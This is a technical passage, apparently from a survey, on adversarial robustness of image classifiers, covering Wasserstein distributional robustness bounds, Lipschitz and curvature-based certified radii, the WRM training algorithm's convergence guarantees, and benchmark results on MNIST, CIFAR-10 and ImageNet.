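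Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, improves on this slope-based bound without assuming that the loss is smooth or even continuous. Chu starts with a growth function G(t), the largest rise in loss that moving any one data point by at most t can cause. G alone does not bound the rise in average loss, because an attacker with an average distance budget can move some points farther than others. Suppose the loss stays at 0 for moves shorter than 1 and jumps to 1 at that distance. An attacker with an average distance budget of 0.1 can move a tenth of the data by 1 and raise the average loss by 0.1, although G(0.1) is 0. Chu proves that the lowest concave curve on or above G always gives a valid bound. In this example, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, so the bound for a budget of 0.1 is exactly 0.1.

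Chu's theorem also applies directly to error counts. If moving a correctly classified data point by less than r never makes it an error, then the error rate rises by at most 2ρ/r² within radius ρ. With r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.005, which allows a root-mean-square move of 0.1, the increase is at most 4 percentage points. However, r is set by the correctly classified point closest to the decision boundary, so one image very near the boundary can make the bound useless.

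Computing G exactly is usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu bounds the growth of each layer and combines the results. This gives a tighter bound for tanh and the sigmoid because they level off. Moving the input of a single tanh unit by 4 can change its output by at most 1.93, while the slope-based bound allows 4. ReLU, softplus and ELU gain nothing because they keep rising at a slope of up to 1. A bounded output helps here, but smoothness alone is not enough, since softplus is smooth and unbounded.

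The gain also shrinks as layers get wider, because the same total movement is spread over more units and each stays far from levelling off. For a move of 4, measured in Euclidean distance, Chu's formula gives 3.70 for a layer of 16 tanh units and 3.995 for a layer of 1,024. Chu tested the certificate on a small network with two layers of 16 tanh units, trained to predict travel times to the centre of Madrid from map coordinates. The certificate was tighter than the slope-based bound throughout, but the test does not show how it would perform on a large image classifier.

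### Larger image networks

For larger networks, recent work trains against shifted distributions but measures the result with attacks. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, object that a γ fixed before training is the right one for some radius, but possibly not for the radius a user wants. They start from the radius and estimate the worst average loss from gradients on the unaltered data. In Euclidean terms the estimate is

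average loss + G₂·√(2ρ)

where G₂ is the root-mean-square length of the loss gradient. The error becomes negligible compared with √(2ρ) as the radius shrinks, but the theorem gives no limit on it at any particular radius. ReLU's flat tangent at −0.1 shows the danger.

Assuming a Lipschitz gradient would turn Bai and colleagues' estimate into a certificate, although they present avoiding this assumption as an advantage. If the loss has smoothness constant L, adding Lρ to the estimate gives a valid upper bound, by the same tangent-plane inequality that limits the error of a one-step attack. For the ELU example, this bound is 0.48, compared with the true value of 0.4, and computing it requires no attack.

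They used the estimate to fine-tune five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted ordinary attacks. The attacker could change some images more than others, as long as the largest pixel change in each image had a root-mean-square average of at most 8/255 across the dataset. Accuracy under this attack rose by 1.2 to 9.7 percentage points across the five networks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Under a fixed limit of 8/255 on every image, two networks improved, and the three originally trained on extra data became slightly worse.

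These gains depend on how strong the attack is. Le and colleagues built a stronger one that collects several altered versions of each image, including some just across the decision boundary, and then solves a linear programme to decide how much probability to move to each. They tested it on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with 84.6% clean accuracy:

| How the limit of 8/255 applies | Accuracy under the strongest attack tried |
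|---|---|
| to every image | 55.5% |
| to the root-mean-square change | 25.2% |
| to the average change | 12.9% |

Accuracy falls by more than half when the attacker can divide the budget unevenly among images, because it can ignore the images that are hard to change. Under the root-mean-square limit, the kind of attack that Bai and colleagues used in their evaluation left this network with 46.7% accuracy, 21 points more than the stronger attack did. Their fine-tuned networks may therefore be less robust to shifted data than reported.

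## What can be guaranteed for a single input?

The useful guarantee for a single input is a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can change the predicted label. A bound on average loss doesn't identify which individual predictions an attacker can change. A bound on the network's slope gives a certified radius for any activation function. For smooth networks, a bound on curvature can give a larger one.

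### From a margin to a radius

The score gap between the correct label and one wrong label equals the margin m at the clean image. The model can predict that wrong label only where the gap is zero or less. If the gap's slope never exceeds K, a perturbation of size ε lowers the gap by at most Kε, so no perturbation smaller than m/K, the Lipschitz radius, can make the model predict that label.

The margin shows little about robustness without the Lipschitz constant K. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 56-layer network whose margin on one CIFAR-10 image was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from that image.

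K is the steepest slope anywhere, though, and the gap may be much flatter near the image. Let g be the length of its gradient at the clean image and C a bound on its curvature. The tangent-plane inequality then gives, for every perturbation δ of length ε,

gap at x + δ ≥ m − gε − (C/2)ε²

The right side falls as ε grows, and it reaches zero at

ε = (√(g² + 2Cm) − g)/C

Entesari and colleagues derived this closed-form radius. When there are several wrong labels, the radius to use is the smallest of those computed for each label. C can be the anchored constant because every perturbation starts from the clean image.

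With a margin of 1, a gradient of length 1 and K = 2, the Lipschitz radius is 0.5. The curvature radius depends on C:

| Curvature bound C | Curvature radius | Larger radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | curvature |
| 4 | 0.50 | equal |
| 10 | 0.36 | Lipschitz |

In general, the curvature radius is larger than the Lipschitz radius when C is below 2K(K − g)/m. This threshold falls as the margin m grows, because the Lipschitz radius grows in proportion to the margin while the curvature radius eventually grows only with its square root. Curvature is therefore more likely to give the larger radius for images close to the decision boundary, where the margin is small. With a margin of 10 in the same example, C would have to be below 0.4.

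The formula fails for ReLU. Suppose the gap is 0.3 − max(0, z) and the clean input is z = −0.1. The gradient and the measured second derivative are both zero there, so the formula would give an unlimited radius. But the label changes at z = 0.3, which is 0.4 from the clean input, so the Lipschitz radius of 0.3 is still correct.

### Proving that an attack exists

The same inequality in the other direction guarantees that an attack will succeed. Moving a distance ε straight down the gradient of the gap leaves it no higher than m − gε + (C/2)ε², which reaches zero at

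ε = (g − √(g² − 2Cm))/C

if 2Cm is at most g². With m and g both 1 and C = 0.4, this distance is 1.38, while the certified radius is 0.85, so the nearest boundary point must lie between the two. With C = 4 the attack formula has no solution. It has one again if the margin falls to 0.1, and the boundary then lies between 0.085 and 0.138. Attack certificates therefore exist mainly for images that are already close to the boundary.

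Entesari and colleagues tested both certificates on a six-layer, fully connected CIFAR-10 network they had trained with a penalty on its curvature bound. They allowed perturbations of Euclidean length up to 36/255 (about 0.14), which is about two-thirds of a grey level per value when spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values. Clean accuracy was 56.19%. Certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 36/255, was 47.16%.

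The attack formula gave a distance for 808 images, and for 645 of them it was within the limit, so true robust accuracy is at most 49.74%. Projected gradient ascent gave a tighter upper bound of 48.46%, since each successful attack proves that the image can be misclassified within the limit. The true figure therefore lies between 47.16% and 48.46%. The attack certificate takes less computation because it needs one gradient instead of a search. However, the gradient step may push some pixels outside their valid range, in which case the misclassified point is not a real image.

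On another CIFAR-10 network, whose slope could not exceed 1, the attack formula worked for only about 150 of some 5,000 correctly classified images. All of them were within 0.07 of a misclassified point.

### Two dual problems

The closed-form radius uses the network's output and gradient at the clean image only. Singla and Feizi instead search for the nearest boundary point numerically, which accounts for how the gap behaves away from that image. They also search for the worst perturbation within a fixed distance ρ. Each problem is hard because of a constraint, which the dual problem replaces with a term in the objective, weighted by a multiplier η.

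Let D be the fastest rate at which the gap can curve downward, and U the fastest rate at which it can curve upward.

| | Nearest boundary point | Worst point within ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | minimise ½‖δ‖² where the gap is 0 | minimise the gap where ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ |
| Objective for a fixed η | ½‖δ‖² + η·gap | gap + (η/2)(‖δ‖² − ρ²) |
| Convex when | −1/U ≤ η ≤ 1/D | η ≥ D |
| Exact when | the gap at the solution is 0 | the solution has length ρ |

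For a correctly classified image, both objectives amount to the penalised attack, applied to the gap instead of the loss:

minimise over δ: gap at x + δ + (γ/2)‖δ‖²

γ is 1/η in the left-hand column and η in the right-hand column. In both columns, the condition for convexity is that γ is at least D.

Let V be the lowest value of the penalised objective for some such γ. On the decision boundary the gap is zero, so the objective equals the penalty, which must therefore be at least V. This certifies a radius of √(2V/γ), because every boundary point is at least that far from the input. Singla and Feizi look for the γ that makes this radius largest. If the gap is zero at the minimiser, the minimiser is a boundary point at exactly the certified distance, so no larger radius is possible.

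A gap of cos z illustrates when the check succeeds. Its slope and curvature never exceed 1, and the boundary point nearest the inputs below is π/2, about 1.571.

| Clean input | Lipschitz radius | Closed-form curvature radius | Radius from the search | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.571 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.496 | 0.571 | 0.571 |

Starting from z = 1, a γ of 1.75 puts the solution exactly on the boundary, and the problem stays convex because 1.75 is above D. Starting from z = 0, γ would have to be 0.64, which is too small to keep the problem convex. In general, the search can confirm the nearest boundary point only if the gap's slope there is at least D times the distance to that point. For a given slope, a lower curvature bound therefore allows the search to confirm boundary points farther away.

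With the same global curvature bound, the search never gives a smaller radius than the closed form, but it takes much more computation. Singla and Feizi try up to 30 values of the multiplier and take up to 20 gradient steps for each, so the search can require 600 gradients for one image and one wrong label.

### What low curvature costs on MNIST

Singla and Feizi's curvature-based robust training combines the curvature penalty with training on the perturbations their attack finds. The results below are for sigmoid networks with an attack radius of 0.5. The last two columns give the share of images for which the search found a provably exact answer.

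| Layers | Weight on curvature | Clean accuracy | Worst perturbation | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0 | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0 | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

The penalty that made the worst perturbation provable for every image lowered clean accuracy by about half a percentage point in two-layer networks and three points in four-layer networks. The four-layer drop may be overstated, because elsewhere in the paper Singla and Feizi report 96.08% for the same sigmoid network, which would make the drop 2.1 points, and 95.24% for its tanh counterpart.

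The nearest boundary point is harder to find because it is often much more than 0.5 away, and the rule above then requires a steeper slope at the boundary.

### Without the penalty, depth ruins the certificate

The curvature bound grows rapidly with depth, which shrinks the certified radius. Singla and Feizi compared their mean certified radius with that of CROWN, which bounds each activation with straight lines. They trained sigmoid networks with a curvature penalty of weight 0.01 and no adversarial training.

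| Layers | Curvature, no penalty | CROWN, no penalty | Curvature, with penalty | CROWN, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.284 | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.246 | 1.078 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.195 | 1.053 | 0.406 |

Without the penalty, going from two layers to four shrinks the curvature radius by a factor of more than 100, while CROWN's radius falls by less than a third. The drop follows from the closed form, which limits the curvature radius to √(2m/C) even when the gradient is zero. Here m is the margin and C is the curvature bound. For the four-layer network trained on worst-case inputs alone, C is 343,582, so the radius is at most about 0.005 for a margin of 5.

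The small radii are due more to the bound than to the network. A four-layer sigmoid network trained on projected gradient attacks kept 96.26% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5, yet its certified accuracy was zero. Curvature-based robust training with a penalty weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy under attack by 1.6 points, to 94.65%, but raised certified accuracy to 93.41%.

These certificates consider only one wrong label per image, the runner-up, which has the second-highest score. Another label's boundary can be closer. If the runner-up trails by 1 and that gap shrinks by 1 per unit of distance, its boundary is 1 away. A label that trails by 1.2 but whose gap shrinks by 3 per unit has a boundary only 0.4 away. In the two-layer network without the penalty, the mean radius was 0.485 for the runner-up and 0.691 for randomly chosen wrong labels, so the runner-up is usually a sensible choice.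 A strict guarantee requires checking all nine wrong digits. The mean radii come from only 150 correctly classified images.

Singla and Feizi derived a related certificate for two-layer ReLU networks by enclosing each ReLU between quadratic curves over the range of inputs it could receive from images within a ball around the original. The mean certified radius was 0.592, compared with 0.501 for CROWN on the same network. The two-layer sigmoid network had a smaller mean radius, 0.485, so smoothness alone gave no advantage after ordinary training.

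### Does the interval baseline suit Euclidean attacks?

At a radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi's two-layer softplus network had a certified accuracy of 69.79% and a clean accuracy of 98.68%. The best ReLU baseline, trained with CROWN-IBP, had a certified accuracy of 44.96% and a clean accuracy of 89.49%. CROWN-IBP combines linear bounds with interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each unit can take.

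Interval arithmetic suits attacks that can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. A Euclidean limit restricts the combined change, and intervals lose that information. Suppose 784 units copy the pixels of an MNIST digit, and a unit in the next layer adds them up with weights of 1/28. Each copied value can change by up to 1.58, so interval arithmetic allows the sum to change by 44. But the values can't all change that much at once, and the sum can actually change by at most 1.58. CROWN-IBP's linear bounds may recover some of this loss. The other baseline, COAP, bounds a ReLU network's outputs with linear inequalities. Singla and Feizi's overview includes COAP's original version among the methods for per-pixel limits.

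The 25-point lead therefore probably overstates the advantage of curvature certificates over what ReLU networks can achieve. The lead also shrinks to about four points at a radius of 0.5 (95.5% versus 91.38% for two-layer networks). On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the two-layer figures were 54.39% and 48.61% at a radius of 1.58.

Softplus alone does not explain the lead either. CROWN-IBP reached 42.36% certified accuracy on two-layer softplus networks, less than on ReLU ones. Softplus helps only when both the certificate and the training use its bounded curvature.

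With four layers, certified accuracy depends heavily on the penalty weight. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.07 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.58 from 6.25% to 53.19% and reduced clean accuracy from 97.80% to 95.60%. At a weight of 0.05, certified accuracy was 44.44%, slightly below the best four-layer ReLU baseline.

### Networks built for Euclidean certificates

A fairer comparison is with a 1-Lipschitz network, in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. If the image changes by some distance, the vector of scores changes by at most that distance. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times that distance, because one score may rise while the other falls. Dividing the margin by √2 therefore gives a certified radius from a single run of the network.

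Entesari and colleagues compared their curvature penalty on CIFAR-10 with CRM, which trains networks for large Lipschitz radii, and with SLL, a type of 1-Lipschitz residual layer. Much larger 1-Lipschitz networks have since appeared, including BRONet in 2025. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports higher certified accuracy than BRONet. Its network replaces convolutions with shifts of the image and keeps its weight matrices orthogonal, so that they preserve vector lengths exactly.

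| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CRM | 4 million | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 4 million | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| SLL | 1 million | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| SLL, curvature penalty | 1 million | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
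| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

On the fully connected network, the curvature penalty gave higher certified accuracy than CRM at every radius, with no loss of clean accuracy. The curvature radius was larger than the Lipschitz radius for every test image. But on a convolutional network, clean accuracy fell from 79.95% with ordinary training to 61.15% with the penalty, and certified accuracy at 36/255 was 49.53%, lower than on the fully connected network. Adding the penalty to SLL lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised certified accuracy by between 1.6 and 5.1 points.

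The large 1-Lipschitz networks perform far better than all of these. Size accounts for some of the difference, since even the smaller LipNeXt in the table has 64 times as many parameters as the fully connected network, so these results don't show how a curvature penalty would perform at that scale. Singla and Feizi's own CIFAR-10 results are weaker still, with a best certified accuracy of 26.5% at radius 0.5, for a two-layer sigmoid network with 45.4% clean accuracy.

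On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A version that Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Randomised smoothing can also certify large networks, but its guarantees hold only with high probability.

All of these certificates depend on correct bounds. Singla and Feizi stop power iteration after 25 steps, which can underestimate the norm, so their radii may be slightly too large. Gram iteration, an alternative, avoids this by approaching the norm from above. Errors in the code can also invalidate certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one Lipschitz certifier that found errors which had allowed a network to be certified on 98.42% of MNIST at radius 1.58, even though attacks succeeded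 within that radius.

### Why the leading certified networks have kinks

LipNeXt's activation takes the absolute value of three-quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. MinMax, which Hu and colleagues call the common choice in this field, sorts values in pairs. They show that this is equivalent to taking the absolute values of half the channels after a rotation. In LipNeXt, MinMax gave a certified accuracy of 72.7% at 36/255, compared with 73.2% for the default activation. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses GroupSort2, the same operation as MinMax, in a 1-Lipschitz ImageNet model.

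These activations all have kinks, which help keep the certificate tight. A certificate based on slope is tight only if the gap changes at close to the maximum rate. An activation with a slope below 1 shrinks the gradient, and this shrinkage builds up over many layers. The absolute value avoids this because its slope is always 1 or −1. No smooth activation of a single number can have this property unless it is a straight line, because a continuous slope can't go from −1 to 1 without passing through zero.

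ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so a plain stack of 1-Lipschitz ReLU layers also loses gradient. Residual connections can restore it. For example, in one variable, an SLL layer with weight 1 computes z − 2·max(0, z), which equals −|z| and has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at z = 0.

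## Does robust training converge, and what does it cost?

A certificate concerns a network whose weights are already fixed. During training the weights change after every batch, and the worst perturbation of each image changes with them. WRM lowers the average robust surrogate loss

F(θ) = average over (x, y) of φ_γ(θ; x, y)

where φ_γ is the value of the penalised attack at its maximum. To lower F by gradient descent, we need its gradient with respect to the weights.

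### The gradient at the attacked input

A change in the weights affects φ_γ in two ways. It changes the loss at the current worst perturbation δ*, and it moves δ* itself. The movement of δ* has no first-order effect, because the penalised objective is flat at its peak. Only the direct change remains:

gradient of φ_γ in θ = gradient of ℓ(θ; x + δ*, y) in θ, with δ* held fixed

Sinha and colleagues prove this for γ > L. A program can therefore run the search, freeze the perturbation it finds, and compute an ordinary weight gradient at the attacked input, without storing the search steps or differentiating through them.

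The argument requires a single worst perturbation. If two perturbations tie for worst, a tiny change in the weights can make either one the worst, and the gradient of φ_γ jumps between two values. The earlier one-variable example shows this if we add a trainable weight b, making the loss f(z + b). Let u be the clean input plus b.

With ReLU, the attacker either stays put or moves up by 1/γ, and the surrogate loss is max(0, u + 1/(2γ)), a ReLU shifted left by 1/(2γ). Its slope in b jumps from 0 to 1 at u = −1/(2γ), where the attacker does equally well by staying or moving. With ELU at scale 1 and γ above 1, the slope rises continuously.

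How quickly the slope rises depends on the distance between γ and L. Let L_w limit how fast the weight gradient changes as the weights move, and let L_c limit how fast it changes as the input moves. Sinha and colleagues show that the gradient of the surrogate changes by at most

L_φ = L_w + L_c²/(γ − L)

times the distance moved in the weights. The last term arises because the worst perturbation itself moves by up to L_c/(γ − L) times that distance. In the ELU example all three constants are 1, so L_φ is γ/(γ − 1), and the surrogate's slope really does change that fast just below u = −1/γ. The value is 2 at γ = 2, 11 at γ = 1.1 and 101 at γ = 1.01. A penalty barely above L still gives a differentiable surrogate, but one whose gradient is reliable only over very short steps.

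### The WRM algorithm and its guarantee

Each training step of WRM has four parts:

1. Draw a training example.
2. Starting from the clean input, climb the penalised objective by gradient ascent (15 steps in the experiments).
3. Compute the weight gradient of the ordinary loss at the perturbed input.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

Suppose each search ends within h of the true maximum. Let Δ be the gap between the starting value of F and its lowest possible value, and let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one example to another. After T steps of a suitable constant size, Sinha and colleagues bound the average squared length of the gradient of F, apart from constant factors, by

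σ·√(L_φ·Δ/T) + L_c²·h/(γ − L)

The first term shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary training on a smooth loss. That rate is slow, because halving the gradient's length takes 16 times as many steps.

The other term doesn't depend on T, so if the attack always stops short of the peak, more training cannot remove the resulting error in the weight gradient. With a smooth loss, reducing this error takes little computation, because each ascent step of size 1/γ multiplies the distance to the peak by at most L/γ. At γ = 2L, 15 steps cut the distance by a factor of at least 32,768. At γ = 1.1L, the guaranteed factor is only about 4, and dividing by γ − L then magnifies the remaining error.

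The theorem lets the weights take any value but requires the same constants to hold for all of them. The single-weight classifier introduced earlier has L = w²/4, so no fixed γ exceeds L for every w. Limiting the weights would fix this, and the algorithm includes a step that moves them back into an allowed set, but the convergence theorem covers only unrestricted weights. *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization* (Gao and Liu, 2026) replaces the fixed constants with a looser smoothness condition. Its method rescales each weight step by the gradient's length and adds momentum. It still requires strong concavity in the perturbation, so γ must still be large.

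The guarantee also covers only the gradient of F, and a small gradient does not imply a robust network. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, note that minimizing such a function is NP-hard in general. Their remark that any point with zero gradient corresponds to a robust classifier is too strong. An ELU network with two or more layers, no bias terms and all weights set to zero has a zero gradient. No attack can change its output, but it gives all ten digits the same probability.

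### How fast could any method be?

Optimisation theorists study a general form of this problem, in which they minimise over an outer variable the maximum over an inner one. The objective is strongly concave in the inner variable but need not be convex in the outer one. The difficulty depends on κ = J/(γ − L), where J is the smoothness constant of the penalised objective in the weights and perturbation together. As γ approaches L, κ goes to infinity.

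Lin and colleagues analyse a simpler method than WRM. It takes one ascent step in the perturbation for each descent step in the weights, and uses a larger step size for the ascent because such methods can cycle when the step sizes are equal. The table shows how the number of gradient evaluations grows with κ and with the target length τ for the gradient of F. Where the objective is concave but not strongly concave in the perturbation, F can have kinks, so the theory uses the gradient of a smoothed version of F.

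| Objective in the perturbation | Result | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | one ascent step per descent step | κ²/τ² | κ³/τ⁴ |
| Strongly concave | best possible | √κ/τ² | κ/τ⁴ |
| Only concave | one ascent step per descent step | 1/τ⁶ | 1/τ⁸ |
| Only concave | proved minimum | 1/τ³ | 1/τ⁶ |

With τ = 0.1 and κ fixed, losing strong concavity raises the minimum number of noisy gradient evaluations from the order of 10,000 to the order of a million.

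The entry κ/τ⁴ dates from September 2026. An existing algorithm already achieved that rate, but the best lower bound grew only with the cube root of κ. Two papers then independently closed the gap for methods that move only along coordinates that earlier gradients have revealed. *Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) constructs a problem with a chain of about JΔ/τ² links that a method must discover in order. Each new link appears only as a gradient of size about τ/√κ in the inner variable. With noise of variance σ², detecting a gradient this small can take about κσ²/τ² evaluations. Multiplying this by the number of links gives the κ/τ⁴ bound.

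Zhang, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, reach the same rate with an objective that looks like a penalised attack. The objective is a function of the inner variable minus a quadratic penalty on its distance from a point that the outer variable controls. The penalty is stronger than the function's curvature. The example with the weight b has this form because b sets the attacker's starting point. But the function in their proof is an artificial chain, and the loss of a trained network may be much easier to optimise.

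In WRM's own theorem, L_φ is at most (1 + κ)J, so the bound on the number of weight updates also grows like κ/τ⁴. The comparison with the lower bounds is only approximate, because they assume noise in the inner gradient too, while WRM can compute that gradient exactly for each example. WRM also needs several ascent steps per update, but it can discard each perturbation after use. A method that takes one ascent step at a time must store the current perturbation of every training image, which takes as much space as the training set.

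Lin and colleagues list the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as a problem that is concave in the perturbation. This is not true in general for a deep network under a hard distance limit, because the limit does not remove any of the loss's peaks. The rates apply to the penalised attack when γ is above L.

### What carries over to ReLU

None of these convergence theorems covers a ReLU network, since each assumes some form of smoothness in the weights and the input, and ReLU has kinks in both. A worse problem than a kink in the surrogate is that the search for an attack can fail, as it does in the one-variable example. At γ = 2 and u = −0.1, the true surrogate loss is 0.15 and has slope 1 in b, so training should lower b. With ReLU, gradient ascent never leaves its starting point, where the weight gradient is 0, so training doesn't change b even though an attack exists. With ELU,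 gradient ascent finds the peak, where the weight gradient is 1, so training lowers b.

Theorists sometimes replace strong concavity with the weaker Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the objective is well below its maximum. This condition allows non-concave objectives, but Zhang and colleagues report that the minimum number of exact gradient evaluations under it grows with κ instead of √κ. The ReLU example fails even this condition, since its gradient is zero at a point 0.15 below the maximum.

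Smoothness can also speed up the outer loop. Some methods compute the gradient for the same training example at two nearby settings, a distance d apart, and use the difference to reduce noise. This works if the average squared difference between the two gradients shrinks in proportion to d². Zhang and colleagues show that the best rate then improves to κ^1.5/τ³ once τ is small enough. A smooth network with bounded weights and inputs meets the condition. For ReLU, the share of examples that cross a kink is typically proportional to d, but the jump in the gradient at the kink doesn't get smaller, so the average squared difference shrinks only in proportion to d.

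### Running time and memory

Sinha and colleagues put WRM's running time at 5 to 10 times that of ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training of the time. Farnia and colleagues measured somewhat larger ratios for deep networks. They trained each for 40 passes through the data on one graphics card:

| Network | Ordinary training | Projected gradient attacks | WRM | WRM ÷ ordinary |
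|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet with ReLU, CIFAR-10 | 229 s | 2,917 s | 3,076 s | 13.4 |
| AlexNet with ELU, CIFAR-10 | 231 s | 2,939 s | 3,094 s | 13.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 315 s | 2,994 s | 3,187 s | 10.1 |
| Convolutional ELU network, MNIST | 55 s | 614 s | 635 s | 11.5 |
| One hidden ELU layer, CIFAR-10 | 22 s | 79 s | 73 s | 3.3 |

Each weight update requires 16 forward and backward passes, 15 for the ascent steps and one for the update itself, while ordinary training requires one, so ratios of this size are unsurprising. WRM took about as long as training on projected gradient attacks with the same number of steps, so the guarantee itself adds almost no training time.

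Replacing ReLU with ELU increased running time by about 1%. A convolution with a 5 × 5 filter over 64 channels needs 1,600 multiplications for each output value, while the activation needs one evaluation. Even if an exponential takes as long as 20 multiplications, it adds only slightly more than 1%. The increase is larger in networks whose layers do less arithmetic per output value.

The memory an activation function needs during training depends on what the program must store for the backward pass. ReLU needs one bit per unit to record whether the unit is on or off. For ELU at scale 1, the slope at a negative input equals the output plus 1, so the program can calculate it from the output, which the next layer already stores to compute its own weight gradients. SiLU and GELU dip below zero and then rise again, so two inputs with different slopes can give the same output, and the program must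 also store the input or recompute it. For 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image and a batch of 128, storing the input takes about 34 extra megabytes per layer at 32-bit precision.

ELU compares less well with ReLU on memory during the attack. The ascent steps need no weight gradients, so a program written for this purpose could store one bit per ReLU unit and discard the outputs, but it would still have to store a full number for each ELU unit.

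Smooth activations can also be built without exponentials. SmeLU joins ReLU's two straight pieces with a parabola. It equals 0 below −β, (z + β)²/(4β) between −β and β, and z above β. Its maximum curvature is 1/(2β), and it exceeds ReLU by at most β/4. With β = ½, it has the same maximum curvature as ELU, so the two are equivalent under the theory. Its slope on the curved piece is √(output/β), which can be computed from the output alone, so SmeLU doesn't need a second copy either.

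### How large an attack the guarantee covers

The worst perturbation equals the gradient of the loss at the attacked input, divided by γ. The guarantee applies when γ exceeds L, so if that gradient is never longer than G, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than G/L.

For three ELU layers of norm 2, the bounds computed from the weights gave a ratio of 8/112, or about 0.07. The true G and L may both be lower, so the true ratio could be larger or smaller. But if the bound of 112 is the only way to guarantee that γ exceeds L, the limit in practice is 0.07.

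Smaller weights extend the reach. Halving the first layer's weights halves G and divides L by four, which doubles G/L. But the scores then change half as much over the same distance, so the network has a harder time telling similar images apart.

In Sinha and colleagues' MNIST experiments, halving γ to allow larger perturbations meant that the search was no longer strongly concave on over 10% of the data. It also made the differences between WRM and the other robust training methods less clear. Lowering γ further improved robustness against a fixed attack by less and less. When a WRM network was attacked with a weaker penalty than the one used in its training, its performance declined gradually.

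With small training perturbations, WRM matched networks trained against attacks with a per-pixel limit. With large ones, WRM did better on clean images and on attacks too small to see, but worse on large attacks, especially those with a per-pixel limit.

In that comparison, the competing methods were trained on perturbations with much greater Euclidean length than WRM's. Sinha and colleagues set those methods' per-pixel limit to the average largest pixel change in WRM's perturbations, which concentrate on a few influential pixels. A perturbation that changes one pixel by 0.5 has Euclidean length 0.5, while one that changes all 784 pixels by 0.5 has length 14. The competing methods' lead on attacks of this larger size is therefore partly a result of how the limits were matched.

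### Why a per-pixel limit falls outside the theory

As the earlier two-pixel example showed, a penalty on the squared largest pixel change adds no downward curvature in some directions, so raising γ doesn't help there. Sinha and colleagues therefore used a heuristic search for this penalty, with no convergence guarantee. The results were again good against small attacks and weaker against large ones.

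A Euclidean guarantee covers per-pixel attacks if its radius is large enough. On MNIST, a limit of 0.1 per pixel allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. This is about 40 times the 0.07 in the three-layer example.

In *MixTrain*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) argue that WRM's bound is useful only for very small perturbations, such as a Euclidean length of at most 0.1, and that its training is ineffective for larger ones, such as 0.1 per pixel. This agrees with the G/L limit and with Sinha and colleagues' own results. Wang, Chen and colleagues also object that WRM cannot support ReLU networks. That is too strong as worded, because WRM runs on ReLU networks but without the guarantee.

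Wang and colleagues' alternative computes proven bounds on the worst-case output for a random sample of the training images, instead of searching for attacks. It does not require smoothness, and it reaches up to 95.2% verified accuracy when the change to each pixel is limited. They report that it trained three times faster than adversarial training, so WRM may not need less computation than methods that prove their bounds.

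### Limiting the weights can improve accuracy

To keep γ above L during training, one can cap the spectral norm of each layer. Farnia and colleagues tested such caps with WRM, choosing the cap that gave the best accuracy on 500 held-out images. The figures below are test accuracy under the WRM attack:

| Network | Without cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet with ReLU, CIFAR-10 | 61% | 65% |
| AlexNet with ELU, CIFAR-10 | 60% | 60% |
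| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 66% | 67% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 63% | 66% |
| One hidden ELU layer, CIFAR-10 | 41% | 50% |
| Two hidden ELU layers, CIFAR-10 | 35% | 52% |
| Convolutional ELU network, MNIST | 92% | 93% |

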